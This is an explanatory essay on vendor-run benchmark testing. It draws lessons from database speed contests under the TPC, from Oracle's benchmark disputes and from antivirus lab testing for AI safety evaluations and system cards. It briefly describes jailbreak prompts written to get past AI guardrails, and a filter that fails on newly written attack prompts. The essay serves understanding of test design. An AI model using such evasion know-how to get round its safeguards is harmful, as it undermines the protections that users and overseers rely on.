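# What antivirus and database benchmark wars teach about vendor-run AI safety testing

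## Why a seller's own test is hard to trust

Software companies publish figures for how well their products work, and in many cases they ran the tests behind those figures themselves. Database vendors advertise speed. Antivirus vendors advertise the share of malicious software, or malware, that their products catch, and the developers of AI models publish reports on how safely their models behave. Buyers can seldom check any of it. Repeating a test takes equipment, time and skill, and people choosing an AI model commonly go by the results in its documentation, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*

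Database and antivirus companies argued over test results long before AI developers had any to publish. Both industries ended up with a body that sets rules, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) for databases and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) for antivirus software. The arguments were mostly about vendor-run tests, in which the seller controls the design, execution or publication. Control over any one of these steps is enough to cast doubt on the result, because the seller profits from a good one.

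### The choices behind a score

A benchmark is a fixed task with scoring rules that lets people compare products. *A New Course on Systems Benchmarking* (Kounev, 2021) describes it as a tool plus a methodology, which can measure performance, reliability or security. The resulting number depends on both the product and four decisions by the tester: which tasks or samples to use, how to configure the product, how to turn raw results into a score, and which results to publish.

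A hypothetical antivirus product catches 99% of old threats and 60% of new ones. If one tester's sample is 90% old threats and 10% new ones, the product scores 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60 = 95.1%. If another tester's sample is half old and half new, it scores 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 60 = 79.5%. Neither tester has cheated or made a mistake. The 90/10 mix might match what home computers encounter in an ordinary month, while the even mix might suit a bank that worries about attacks nobody has seen before.

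The mix of old and new threats can also determine which product scores higher. Suppose a rival product catches 90% of old threats and 80% of new ones. It scores 89.0% on the 90/10 set, about six points behind, and 85.0% on the even set, more than five points ahead. The two products tie when old threats make up roughly 69% of the samples, so each vendor can choose a defensible mix that favors its own product. Real products show gaps between old and new samples as large as the one in this example. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that an AI safety filter scored 91.0% on published test prompts and 33.8% on newly written ones.

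Configuration can change a score just as much. Raasveldt, Holanda and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Benchmarking Considered Difficult*, timed three database systems on one standard query and presented the results as three separate contests. PostgreSQL (9.73 seconds) beat MariaDB (12.18), SQLite (8.19) beat PostgreSQL, and MariaDB (4.7) beat SQLite. MariaDB went from slowest to fastest because in the last contest it stored its numbers in floating-point form, which is approximate, instead of as exact decimals. The benchmark's rules allow either. The paper also cites an experiment by Purohith and colleagues in which one setting changed SQLite's speed by a factor of 28. None of the 16 papers that Purohith's group surveyed reported the settings a reader would need to interpret the results.

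A vendor can skew a comparison with a competitor in its own favour without acting in bad faith. Its engineers know how to tune their own product and have little reason to spend a week tuning someone else's. Raasveldt and colleagues show how easily a tester can put a product at a disadvantage by accident. A query took 1.58 seconds on a copy of the MonetDB database with its debugging checks switched on and 0.87 seconds on an optimised copy, and people get the slower copy if they compile the source code without asking for the optimised one.

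Scoring rules determine what counts as success. If an antivirus test counts only the threats caught, a product that blocked every file on the computer would get a perfect score. Jon Peddie Research has published the observation that hardware makers naturally build their benchmarks around the measures that make their products look best.

Selective publication is the hardest of the four choices to detect. A vendor that runs ten tests and publishes only the best one may describe that test accurately, but a reader cannot know about the other nine.

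### Who runs the test, and who can bury the result

A vendor that tests its own product makes all four choices and can suppress any result it dislikes. David Harley, a researcher at the antivirus vendor ESET, argued in SC Media's *The “caught red-handed” league* that such tests will "play to the strengths of the home team" even when nobody falsifies data, since a vendor is unlikely to test for functions it never meant to build. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict of interest inside AI companies, where safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test's scope or sign off early so that a model ships on time.

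When a vendor commissions a test, it pays an outside laboratory to run it but often still controls whether the result is published. The British laboratory SE Labs explains in *Public and private testing* that a vendor paying for a report on a single product may decide whether to publish after learning the score. The published reports will therefore lean towards products that did well, however carefully the laboratory worked. SE Labs will not publish a comparison of several vendors' products if only one vendor paid for it, because readers would wonder how many unpublished runs came before the favourable one. The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives labels commissioned tests. For example, its page of *Single Product Tests and Reviews* marks a 2025 test of McAfee's Scam Detector as commissioned by McAfee. Readers can see from such a label who paid for the test, but they still can't see tests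 that were never published.

In a non-commissioned test, the laboratory starts the work and pays for it, so the laboratory, not the vendor, can withhold a result. A vendor may ask to be left out, but under AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) the tester can refuse unless its test plan allowed vendors to opt out. A test can also go ahead without vendors taking part. AMTSO's page for the *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), a laboratory test of eight products, lists six whose vendors had not taken up participant status. That status gives a vendor the right to check its product's settings and comment on the results in return for certain disclosures.

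Laboratories still get much of their money from the companies they test, though. According to AV-Comparatives' *Funding*, vendors enter its main public test series for free, but may pay afterwards for consultancy and for the right to print the laboratory's logo. The laboratory maintains in its *Fee structure* that these fees do not influence results. SE Labs also funds its comparative tests by selling consultancy to vendors, and it makes them commit to publication before the test begins, so that they can't withdraw if they score badly. Under AMTSO's *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018), testers should disclose significant financial ties of this sort. Disclosure seems the right response, because the arrangement isn't improper but does leave the laboratories less than fully independent.

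A public body, such as a government institute, has no product to sell and no vendor customers to keep. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test AI models before release. The institute formally decides whether to publish, and may have its own reasons for keeping a finding confidential. But the developer also has a say, because the institute needs access to a model that is not yet on sale. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant outsiders non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

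### What the tests measure

A database stores records, such as orders or bank balances, and answers requests about them. A database benchmark supplies the data and a list of requests, and the tester measures how long the requests take or how many the system completes in a given time. Comparing speed alone would favour whoever used the most expensive computer, so buyers also look at the ratio of price to performance. The technical publisher InformIT gives the five-year capital cost of the equipment as one way to measure price.

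An antivirus test runs a product against a collection of harmful items and records its detection rate, the share it catches. AMTSO's *Whole Product Testing Guidelines* (2018) acknowledges that many tests long concentrated on that figure alone. But products also produce false positives, which are harmless items wrongly treated as harmful. These waste users' time and can disable software they need, so a product with a high detection rate and many false positives may be worse than one that catches somewhat less malware but leaves legitimate programs alone. For this reason, AMTSO advises testers to report several measurements. It also warns them to check their samples, because a product loses marks for correctly ignoring a harmless program that the tester has misclassified as malware.

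A guardrail is software around an AI model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Testing one is much like testing antivirus software. The tester feeds it harmful and harmless prompts and counts how many of each it handles correctly. Some of the harmful prompts are jailbreaks, written to get past an AI system's safeguards. As with antivirus software, the choice of samples affects the result. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test set covering eight subject areas, compared 19 guardrail models and found that they specialise, so a vendor could improve its ranking by testing in the areas where its product is strong.

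A system card is a report, usually released with an AI model, in which the developer describes the model and its safety tests. Some system cards include findings from outside testers, but the developer writes the document and decides what goes in. Reuel and colleagues studied how much detail developers disclose about social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental harm, comparing 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. On a scale from 0 to 3 for detail, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the researchers found outside papers by searching for these topics, while a release report scored zero on every topic it left out. The scale also measures only disclosure, and a tester can describe a poor test in great detail. Still, the study's interviews were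 consistent with the scores. One person at a commercial developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

### Fixed workloads and opponents who adapt

The database cases differ from the security and AI cases in a way that affects nearly every remedy. A customer's requests to a database may grow or change over the years, but not because the database has become good at answering them. Security products and AI safeguards face attackers who change their methods after seeing how a defence responds. A malware author can test a new file against an antivirus product and alter the file until no alarm goes off. Someone attacking an AI guardrail can keep rewording a request.

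Unlike database scores, security scores therefore go out of date. A database that answered a query in 8.19 seconds will do so again next year on the same machine with the same settings. A 95% detection rate describes one set of threats at one time, and the people who write the next set have every reason to make them harder to detect. AV-Comparatives continually revises its methods to keep pace with new malware. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

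Tuning a product to a known test is a problem for both database benchmarks and AI safety tests. A standard database benchmark is fully public beforehand, so a vendor can optimise for its requests and end up slower on similar ones that real customers send. The AI equivalent is data contamination, in which a model trains on questions that testers later use, and its score rises without a matching gain in ability. A tuned database still delivers the advertised speed on the advertised task, but a safeguard that blocks only the attacks in a public collection gives little protection, because attackers can read the collection too.

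Openness is the obvious remedy, but it is riskier when there is an opponent. A database vendor can publish its data, settings and prices so that anyone can repeat the test, without harming anyone. AMTSO has to ask antivirus testers to explain enough about their samples for vendors to see why they are relevant, but not so much that a vendor could influence the result. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers already withhold some details of how they assess chemical and biological threats, on the grounds that the information could be misused.

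### Why vendors test their own products anyway

Vendors have fair reasons to test their own products. They understand the settings better than outsiders do, and a laboratory that misconfigures a product will produce a wrong score, just as a biased vendor would. Raasveldt and colleagues are suspicious of vendor benchmarks, but they still suggest involving representatives of each system in a comparison so that someone competent configures each one. Vendors also have information that outsiders lack. Only the developer of an AI model can report with authority where its training data came from or what working conditions its content moderators had.

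Vendors also see the product before anyone else, when faults are easiest to fix and have not yet harmed a customer. Early access proved useful when the two government institutes tested unreleased AI models and found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. Because outsiders found these problems, the example counts against relying only on a developer's own staff, but the developers still had to make the repairs.

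A test meant to help a vendor fix its product can mislead when it is used as advertising. The laboratory SE Labs has a rule against publishing reports on what it calls development projects, in which its staff run attacks while the vendor's engineers adjust the product until it performs as well as it can. SE Labs doesn't publish these results because it helped produce them and thinks a public report would mislead readers.

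## The database speed contests and the Transaction Processing Performance Council

Database vendors in the early 1980s advertised their speed in transactions per second (tps), and each vendor decided what to count as a transaction. A transaction is a group of changes to a database that must all take effect or not at all, such as lowering a bank balance and recording who withdrew the money. Some transactions need far more work than others, so a buyer who saw 100 tps in one brochure and 50 in another could conclude very little. Vendors also had no common way of pricing a system of a given speed.

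Jim Gray, a researcher at the computer maker Tandem, proposed a standard transaction and a standard price in *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (1985). He signed it "Anon et al." and published a short version in the trade magazine *Datamation* on April Fools' Day. According to *Not just correct, but correct and fast* (DeWitt and Levine, 2008), Gray wrote nearly all of the paper but shared the credit with two dozen people, 14 of whom worked for vendors. The anonymity protected contributors who had supplied speed figures for their own employers' products.

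### The DebitCredit transaction

Gray based the model on a real purchase. In 1973 Bank of America wanted to put 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts on a computer system that could handle 100 transactions per second (tps) at peak. One vendor bid $5 million and another $25 million, or $50,000 and $250,000 per tps. The bank took the cheaper bid, and people in the industry started comparing systems by price per tps.

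The benchmark, called DebitCredit, imitates a customer paying in or withdrawing money at a branch. For each transaction the system does the following:

1. It reads a 100-byte message from the teller's terminal.
2. It updates the balance of the customer's account.
3. It adds a line to a history file, which keeps 90 days of records.
4. It updates the teller's total.
5. It updates the branch's total.
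6. It sends a 200-byte reply to the terminal.
7. It commits the transaction, making all the changes permanent at once.

The test program picks a branch and one of its tellers at random. It then picks an account, 85% of the time at the same branch and otherwise at another. A system can keep the few branch and teller records in memory, but it will probably need the disk for an account chosen at random from millions.

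Gray's definition uses the peak rate at which 95% of transactions get a response in under one second. Without that limit, a vendor could keep the machine constantly busy by letting requests queue, and report a high rate while customers waited.

The database also has to grow with the claimed speed. A teller starts a transaction every 100 seconds on average, so the bank's 10,000 tellers generate 100 tps. A vendor claiming 10 tps may shrink everything to a tenth, while a vendor claiming 1,000 tps must simulate 100,000 tellers and 100 million accounts. According to DeWitt and Levine, Gray wanted to stop vendors from using a database small enough to fit in memory. Computers then typically had 2 to 4 megabytes of memory, and the full account file took up a gigabyte.

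Gray calculated cost by adding up five years of the vendor's hardware, software and maintenance in the machine room, then dividing by the tps. He left out terminals, communication lines, programming and staff, and acknowledged in the 1985 paper that the resulting figure is typically about a fifth of what a system really costs to own. He defended it by saying that this was the amount on the vendor's bid and that anyone with a price list could calculate it.

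The paper gives figures for five unnamed systems, from "Lean and Mean", with 400 tps at $40,000 per tps, to "Funny", with 1 tps at $400,000 per tps. Vendors produced these numbers themselves, and the paper notes that customers typically reported costs three to five times as high and a small fraction of the speed. Gray suspected that vendors tuned their systems perfectly for the test, while customers were busy just getting theirs to work.

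### A laptop that beat the mainframes

Twenty years later, Gray showed how much a single rule can matter. *Thousands of DebitCredit Transactions-Per-Second* (Gray and Levine, 2005) reports that a Toshiba tablet computer costing about $2,000 averaged 8,346 tps on DebitCredit. In 1987, Tandem needed a ten-million-dollar machine to reach 208 tps.

Their database held 10 million accounts, the right number for a system doing 100 tps. They had also cut each account record from 100 bytes to about 25, so the accounts took up 250 megabytes and fitted in the laptop's memory. Once warmed up, the machine read no accounts from disk and wrote only the log and the history file.

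In a section headed "Why these tps results are bogus", Gray and Levine calculate what the scaling rule would have required. At 8,300 tps, the rule requires a bank with 830 million customers, whose records need 420 gigabytes of disk and at least 80 gigabytes of memory. The laptop had 74 gigabytes of disk and 1 gigabyte of memory. With a database of the proper size, disk and memory would have limited the system long before the processor did. They had also left out the messages to and from terminals, and they kept the recovery log on the same disk as the data, so one failure could destroy both.

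A reader who saw only the figure of 8,346 could not have known any of this. The system stalled for 20 to 30 seconds at a time, yet the runs still met a later version of the response-time rule, which requires 90% of transactions to finish within two seconds. Gray and Levine were celebrating twenty years of cheaper hardware and weren't using the comparison to sell anything, so they listed their departures from the rules, which vendors in the 1980s had less reason to do.

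### Record claims without a referee, 1985–1988

Vendors already had a looser test, TP1, which began inside IBM. It used much the same bank transaction but ran it in batches, and leaving out the network and the pauses of human users inflated the score. Kim Shanley, the administrator of the council that later replaced TP1, adds in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (1998) that the test was poorly defined and that nobody supervised its use. According to Shanley, DebitCredit did nothing at first to improve matters. Vendors often deleted its key requirements and published the results under its name.

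Database vendors of the time advertised their speeds as competitive records. In November 1988, Oracle advertised a "world record" of 265 transactions per second on an Amdahl mainframe, which beat 240 from a cluster of 16 Tandem computers (Datamation, 1988). Oracle credited the record to "industry standard benchmarks". The comparison was fair only if both companies had followed the same version of the rules, and no one yet had the authority to check.

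A quarrel between Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and IBM shows how far two tests of the same machine could diverge. Tech Monitor reported at the time that DEC had published DebitCredit results of 5.0 and 7.3 transactions per second (tps) for two IBM computers, with an outside auditor's approval. IBM hired its own consultant to repeat the tests and got 17.1 and 22.1. DEC objected that IBM had simulated only 10 terminals for each tps, where DEC had used 100. IBM ran the tests again DEC's way, and its figures fell to 15.8 and 20.8, so the number of terminals accounted for only about a tenth of the gap. Neither side could explain the rest, because DEC had not released its promised report and said it had not seen full details of IBM's tests. Both companies had brought in outsiders, but each had chosen its own, and the dispute remained unsettled.

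Tandem had meanwhile taken a more open approach with its 1987 result of 208 tps. Gray had the company publish a full account of the test and submit to an independent audit, according to a TPC tribute to him. The auditor was Tom Sawyer, a consultant and former IBM engineer. TPC's *Tom Sawyer* (2002) credits him with working out the audit procedures and the signed letter of attestation that the council later adopted.

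Omri Serlin, an industry analyst who published a newsletter on fault-tolerant computers, then campaigned for a body to oversee the tests. On 10 August 1988 he persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council, and he served as its chairman, treasurer and administrator for two years, according to TPC's *Omri Serlin* (2001). By the time of the Tech Monitor article the following year, the council had 27 members, including DEC and IBM.

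### Which rules came first

TPC published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. It was based on DebitCredit but specified details that DebitCredit had left open. The council relaxed the response-time limit to 90% of transactions within two seconds. It also required 10 terminals per tps, which settled the point DEC and IBM had argued over. Shanley's history shows that the council added most later rules after problems arose.

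| Rule | Adopted | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Response limit, database scaling, price per tps | November 1989 | Gray's 1985 paper |
| Full disclosure report | November 1989 | Tandem's 1987 test |
| Tests of transaction guarantees | November 1989 | Vendors reporting peaks that no working system could sustain |
| Procedure for challenging a result | 1990–1991 | Complaints from rivals about the first results |
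| Limits on advertising | June 1991 | Campaigns that stretched TPC results |
| Ban on benchmark specials | September 1993 | A charge against Oracle |
| Compulsory audit | September and December 1993 | The same charge |

With each result, a vendor must publish a full disclosure report giving the configuration, settings and prices that someone else would need to check and repeat the test. The report made challenges possible because a competitor's engineers could search it line by line for a broken rule.

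Gray wrote the clause on the transaction guarantees known as ACID. Atomicity means that a transaction happens completely or not at all. Consistency means that it breaks none of the database's rules. Isolation keeps simultaneous transactions from corrupting each other's results, and durability means that committed changes survive a crash. Enforcing each guarantee takes time, so a vendor could report a higher speed by quietly weakening one. DeWitt and Levine write that the durability tests uncovered "countless recovery bugs", some in products that vendors thought mature.

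Members kept arguing over the clause. After TPC-C came out in 1992, one database vendor repeatedly pushed for a weaker form of isolation, which would let a transaction read the same record twice and get two different values. Gray had left the council by then, but he cancelled other plans, flew to San Diego in 1993 to argue that this would permit wrong answers, and won.

Vendors also competed through the prices they quoted. The TPC counted terminals in a system's price, so vendors all quoted the cheapest terminal on the market. Raab reports in *TPC-C* that even these made up a substantial part of the total, so in 1995 the council dropped terminals from TPC-C's price to return attention to the parts that differed between systems.

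Anyone, including a vendor's competitors, may also challenge a result before TPC's Technical Advisory Board, which investigates and makes a recommendation. The full council then votes, and if it finds a serious breach, it removes the result from the official list. The voters are mostly rivals of the company whose result is in question. Nearly all of the 47 members listed in TPC (1994) sold computers or software, and the few exceptions included the Australian government and the accountants KPMG Peat Marwick. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults, which is an advantage, but they also decide whether the result stands.

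The council asked members to be accurate, open and careful when they used TPC results in advertising, and it could order a retraction or impose a fine. Shanley thought in 1998 that the policy had stopped companies from claiming results they did not have. But Shanley conceded that journalists, analysts and customers felt TPC had not done enough to stop "benchmarketing", the industry's term for claiming more in advertisements than a result supports.

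Members also disagreed about what to measure. TPC-B, from August 1990, was TP1 brought under the council's rules. Some members objected that leaving out the network and terminals would raise speeds and lower prices. Companies that sold only servers or database software thought the benchmark represented their products fairly. Its supporters won the vote, but Shanley writes that users and analysts never accepted TPC-B as they had TPC-A.

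TPC-C was a bigger step. It models a wholesale supplier taking orders, with nine tables instead of four and five kinds of transaction running at the same time: entering an order, taking a payment, checking an order's status, arranging deliveries and checking stock. The score, tpmC, counts only new orders completed per minute, but the system also has to handle the other four kinds of transaction.

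The change could alter which machine looked faster. Raab lists early results for computers that vendors tested on both benchmarks. On TPC-A, IBM's RS/6000 Model 570 scored 128.5 tps against 74.9 for Hewlett-Packard's HP 9000 H40, a lead of about 70%. On TPC-C, the Hewlett-Packard machine led by 14%, with 407 orders a minute to IBM's 356. Both companies followed the rules both times. A buyer who relied on TPC-A, the simpler test, to choose between them for order processing would have picked the slower machine.

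### Oracle's discrete transactions

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database solely to inflate its TPC-A scores. The feature, "discrete transactions", held back a short transaction's changes until it committed, so the database did not have to keep records for undoing them. Standish argued that a typical customer would not use the feature, and that Oracle had therefore violated the spirit of TPC's rules. The industry uses the term "benchmark special" for a feature or version of a product whose main purpose is to raise a benchmark score.

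Oracle replied that it had followed the specification exactly. Shanley writes that Oracle had some justification, since the rules required only that the software be commercially available and did not mention benchmark specials. A vendor could meet the rule by adding a benchmark special to an obscure part of a product it actually sold.

The newsgroup thread *Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (1993) suggests that database users were divided. One contributor, who claimed no connection with Oracle, pointed out that IBM had built a comparable feature called field calls in 1976, nine years before DebitCredit appeared, so somebody must have needed it for real work. On this view, the critics were mistaking their own applications for the average one, since TPC-A represented systems with many users making very light transactions. Another post called the quarrel over Oracle a distraction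 because every vendor optimises for a benchmark once it exists. The writer thought vendors had already "cracked" both TPC-A and TPC-B.

The TPC never ruled on whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special, but in September 1993 it passed Clause 0.2, which prohibits anything whose "primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" without a corresponding use in real applications. The clause took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994, and by October Oracle had withdrawn all its results rather than test the feature against it. Applying the clause takes a good deal of judgement, because a council can seldom prove what a company's primary purpose was, and almost any optimisation will help some customer. Even so, the clause gave rivals new grounds for a challenge.

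The compulsory audit probably mattered more in practice. Until 1993 TPC "highly recommended" an independent audit but did not require one. It could strike out a bad result, but only after the vendor had advertised it and competitors had lost sales. From the end of 1993, an auditor certified by TPC had to approve each test before the vendor could submit or publicise the result. Five years later, Shanley judged that the auditors had stopped most bad results from becoming public, though challenges continued. In 2008, DeWitt and Levine still described rumours of benchmark specials as commonplace.

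### Answers worked out in advance

TPC-D, which the council approved in April 1994, tested a different kind of work. Its 17 long, complex queries were the sort an analyst might run on a company's sales records. The benchmark was meant to represent questions that nobody could foresee, but its queries were public.

Suppose a manager asks for total sales by region and month. A database normally reads every sale and adds them up, which can take hours. With a materialised view, the database calculates the totals beforehand and stores them in a small table. When the manager asks, the database automatically uses the stored totals, so the manager doesn't have to reword the question.

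Many customers wanted materialised views. ESJ's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights* (1999) quotes a Microsoft product manager who had seen them cut hours of work to seconds but also noted that they move processing onto the other transactions in the database. An analyst, Mike Schiff, warned that they don't help someone who has wrongly guessed which questions will be asked, but vendors running TPC-D knew the questions in advance.

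The dispute peaked after Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, offered $1 million to anyone who could show that Microsoft's SQL Server 7.0 was less than 100 times slower than Oracle's fastest database on a TPC-D query. *Re: Microsoft destroys TPC-C records!* (Norris, 2000) reproduces a contemporary account. Microsoft pointed out that Oracle had set its record on a Sun computer costing $9.66 million. It also charged that Oracle and other vendors had computed the answers while loading the data, a stage that did not count towards the execution times. Microsoft had an interest in making this charge because its own product did not yet support materialised views.

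TPC's documents support Microsoft's main point. *TPC Benchmark Status* (Shanley, 1999) reported that execution times on several queries had "plunged nearly to zero" because vendors had moved much of the work into the loading phase. The council did not regard this as cheating. Everyone who discussed it there agreed that the technology was valuable to customers and that TPC-D had helped to bring it forward, and every vendor was free to use it. Clause 0.2 therefore did not rule it out, but the technology still made the benchmark worthless as a measure of how a database handles unexpected questions.

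The TPC responded by splitting the benchmark in two in April 1999. TPC-R allowed vendors to prepare for the queries, as a company does for its regular monthly reports. TPC-H restricted such preparation to again measure performance on unplanned queries. Nambiar and Poess write in *The Making of TPC-DS* (2006) that TPC-R never attracted notable attention, and the council withdrew it in January 2006.

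TPC-H lasted, but Nambiar and Poess, who worked for Hewlett-Packard and Oracle, openly described its faults. It had few distinct queries, and engineers who knew them beforehand could still tune the software to favour them. Its rule for enlarging the database also produced unrealistic data, with the imaginary retailer selling 20 billion different parts to 15 billion customers at the largest size. Its successor, TPC-DS, has 99 queries whose details change at random, and it allows precomputed answers only for the retailer's catalogue sales data. Databricks and Snowflake quarrelled over TPC-DS in 2021.

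### An advertisement without a result

On 27 August 2009 Oracle began running advertisements in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* that claimed "Sun + Oracle is Faster". Oracle was comparing itself with IBM's published TPC-C result of about 6 million tpmC, and promised its own figures for 14 October. iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads*, whose headline gives the fine in Australian dollars, reports that IBM complained to the council.

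TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation for Violations* (2009) found that Oracle had no TPC result when it published the claim. The council's rules require members to base such claims on official results that are already public. The council fined Oracle and ordered it to stop running the advertisement. eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009) reports that the fine was $10,000 and cites a TPC spokesman as saying that the council had fined companies before but had never announced it publicly. An InformationWeek report quoted in Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009) says the previous penalty was $5,000, against Microsoft in 2005.

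Oracle then produced the result. TPC's *Sun SPARC Enterprise T5440 Cluster with Oracle Database 11g* (2009), a summary dated 3 November, gives 7,646,486.7 tpmC, roughly a quarter more than IBM. The advertisement had been right about which system was faster, but no reader could check that when it appeared. The case is a useful test of the rule because TPC penalised the lack of evidence without needing to decide whether the claim was true.

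The summary also discloses the price of each item, from $9.6 million of flash storage at list price down to power cables and blank panels, along with the discounts. It includes the auditor's name, François Raab, and the rule that vendors may use only discounts open to any customer, not individually negotiated ones. The total is $18,083,745, or $2.36 per tpmC. Readers can see that Oracle tested 12 servers with 4,800 flash modules, and can dispute whether anyone would buy such a system to process orders.

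The fine was a weak deterrent because it was trivial next to the cost of an $18 million system or an advertising campaign in two international publications. Any deterrent effect came from the publicity and the order to withdraw the advertisement. The TPC could penalize Oracle only because Oracle was a member and had agreed to follow its policies.

### Did the contests make databases better?

One of the improvements was the stored procedure, a feature Sybase introduced that lets a customer keep a small program inside the database. It cut the number of message exchanges between the application and the database from four to one for each DebitCredit transaction. Sybase was clearly faster than its competitors until they added the feature. DeWitt and Levine also report that vendors run TPC benchmarks on new versions of their software to check that nothing has become slower.

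The aggregate figures are more impressive but harder to interpret. Gray and Levine calculate that performance per dollar on TPC benchmarks rose 58% a year from 1990 to 2005, or about a hundredfold per decade. *A Measure of Transaction Processing 20 Years Later* (2005) attributes the gains on DebitCredit since 1985 to better hardware, better software, the use of many processors at once and the move from mainframes to mass-produced machines. Most of these gains would have happened without the council. Even the part due to software includes some gamesmanship. The best TPC-A score rose 111-fold in a few years, but Shanley says real systems did not improve that much. The earliest tests were badly tuned, and vendors learned from one another how to run the benchmark well.

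The contests also drew effort away from other work. For ten years the major vendors concentrated on simple transactions and, according to DeWitt and Levine, made almost no progress in query optimisation, the part of a database that decides how to carry out a complicated request. Teradata, which specialised in such requests, came to dominate the market for very large data warehouses. DeWitt may not be neutral, having helped design an earlier benchmark that timed the individual operations in complex queries and lost out to DebitCredit. But the industry analyst Curt Monash, in *Historical significance of TPC benchmarks* (Monash Research, 2009), found the basic complaint hard to dispute. Monash had advised vendors in the 1990s to raise their TPC scores or suffer in the market. Monash thought that TPC-A and TPC-B had spurred real product development, but knew of little practical effect from TPC-H.

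A benchmark's age seems to explain much of the disagreement. A new test exposes ordinary weaknesses, and fixing them helps customers as well. Five or six years after TPC-C's launch, Raab wrote that vendors had already made most of the easy improvements and that engineers were optimising for the benchmark "rather than for general applicability to real-life operations". Raab considered this a basic law of benchmarks and blamed it for the end of TPC-A. This criticism is more believable because it was awkward for Raab, who made a living from TPC tests.

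If Raab is right, a testing body has to keep replacing its tests, and TPC's record on that is mixed. It retired TPC-A and TPC-B in 1995, when TPC-C was ready to replace them. TPC-C's first result, in 1992, was 54 tpmC at $188,562 per tpmC, and TPC's *Download Current Specs/Source* (2025) still lists the benchmark as active. TPC-H is also still active, nearly two decades after Nambiar and Poess listed its defects. Vendors that have spent heavily on a benchmark have some reason to want it kept, and changing it makes past scores useless for comparison.

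### TPC today

The council has shrunk from 47 members in 1994 to 24 full members at the time of the Oracle fine. By 2026 it had about 21, most of them American or Chinese, according to a talk that year at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference. Companies still submit results, and in June 2026 TPC listed new TPC-H results from the server makers Dell and HPE. By TPC's formula, Dell's system answered about 5.5 million queries an hour on a terabyte of data, and it cost about $137,000 in total. HPE's system handled 30 terabytes and cost about $4.4 million. The recent TPC-DS entries come from Chinese cloud companies, including Tencent in October 2024 and China Telecom Cloud in February 2025, according to TPC (2025).

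TPC also has an artificial intelligence benchmark, TPCx-AI, which measures how many standard machine-learning jobs a system completes per minute. Like the older tests, it reports a price for each unit of speed. Lenovo submitted a result in May 2026 of 1,272 jobs a minute at $168.29 for each job per minute, which implies a system costing about $214,000. TPC (2026) warns against comparing scores between the benchmark's two versions and calls comparisons between different database sizes misleading. TPCx-AI and MLPerf, the AI hardware benchmark from another industry body, MLCommons, both test speed and don't test whether a model behaves safely.

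The council has recently tried to involve people outside the large vendors. At its 2025 conference, it asked for a better way to share results from HammerDB (2026), a tool that anyone can use to run database tests. The version released in June 2026 saves each result in a file with details of the system and the test, and users can post the file to a public TPC collection.

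## Licences that forbid publishing test results

A customer who tests Oracle's database with the benchmarking tool HammerDB needs Oracle's written consent to publish the result. Many software licences contain a similar condition, known as a DeWitt clause. It is named after David DeWitt, the University of Wisconsin researcher who helped design the Wisconsin Benchmark, on which Oracle's database did badly.

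### The Wisconsin benchmark

In 1981 DeWitt's group was finishing DIRECT, an experimental machine that spread database work over several processors, and wanted to know how fast it was. DeWitt recalls in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that no standard test existed. Real company data was awkward to use because testers can seldom find a query that selects exactly a tenth of the records. DeWitt, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill therefore generated artificial tables of up to 10,000 records and filled the columns with numbers in controlled ranges. If a column holds the values 0 to 99 in equal shares, a query for any one value returns 1% of the table.

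The benchmark timed basic operations one at a time, with a single user on the machine. *Benchmarking Database Systems* (Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill, 1983) ran it on DIRECT and several other systems and published the results under the products' real names. The table gives some of the timings. An index is a lookup structure that saves the database from reading every record, and a join combines records from two tables.

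| Task | Oracle | Commercial INGRES | IDM 500 with accelerator | SQL/DS | DIRECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select 100 of 10,000 records, no index | 194.2 s | 38.4 s | 21.6 s | 15.1 s | 43.0 s |
| Select 1,000 of 10,000 records, with index | 130.0 s | 18.9 s | 8.7 s | 27.5 s | 46.0 s |
| Join two tables, no index | over 300 min | 1.8 min | over 300 min | 2.2 min | 10.2 min |
| Reduce 10,000 records to 100 distinct ones | 828.5 s | 26.4 s | 22.3 s | 28.8 s | 2,068.0 s |
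| Add one record, no index | 1.2 s | 1.4 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s | not working |

Oracle's worst result was on the simplest task, selecting 100 records. It took 194 seconds, while the next slowest system, the university version of INGRES, took 53. Other systems also did badly on some tasks. Like Oracle, the IDM 500, a special-purpose database machine, took more than five hours to do the join, and the researchers' own system, DIRECT, was the slowest at removing duplicates. Oracle was slightly faster than commercial INGRES at adding a record.

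The researchers wrote that they were "very puzzled" by how long Oracle took to run such a trivial query. They could not find the cause but concluded that the system had "serious performance problems".

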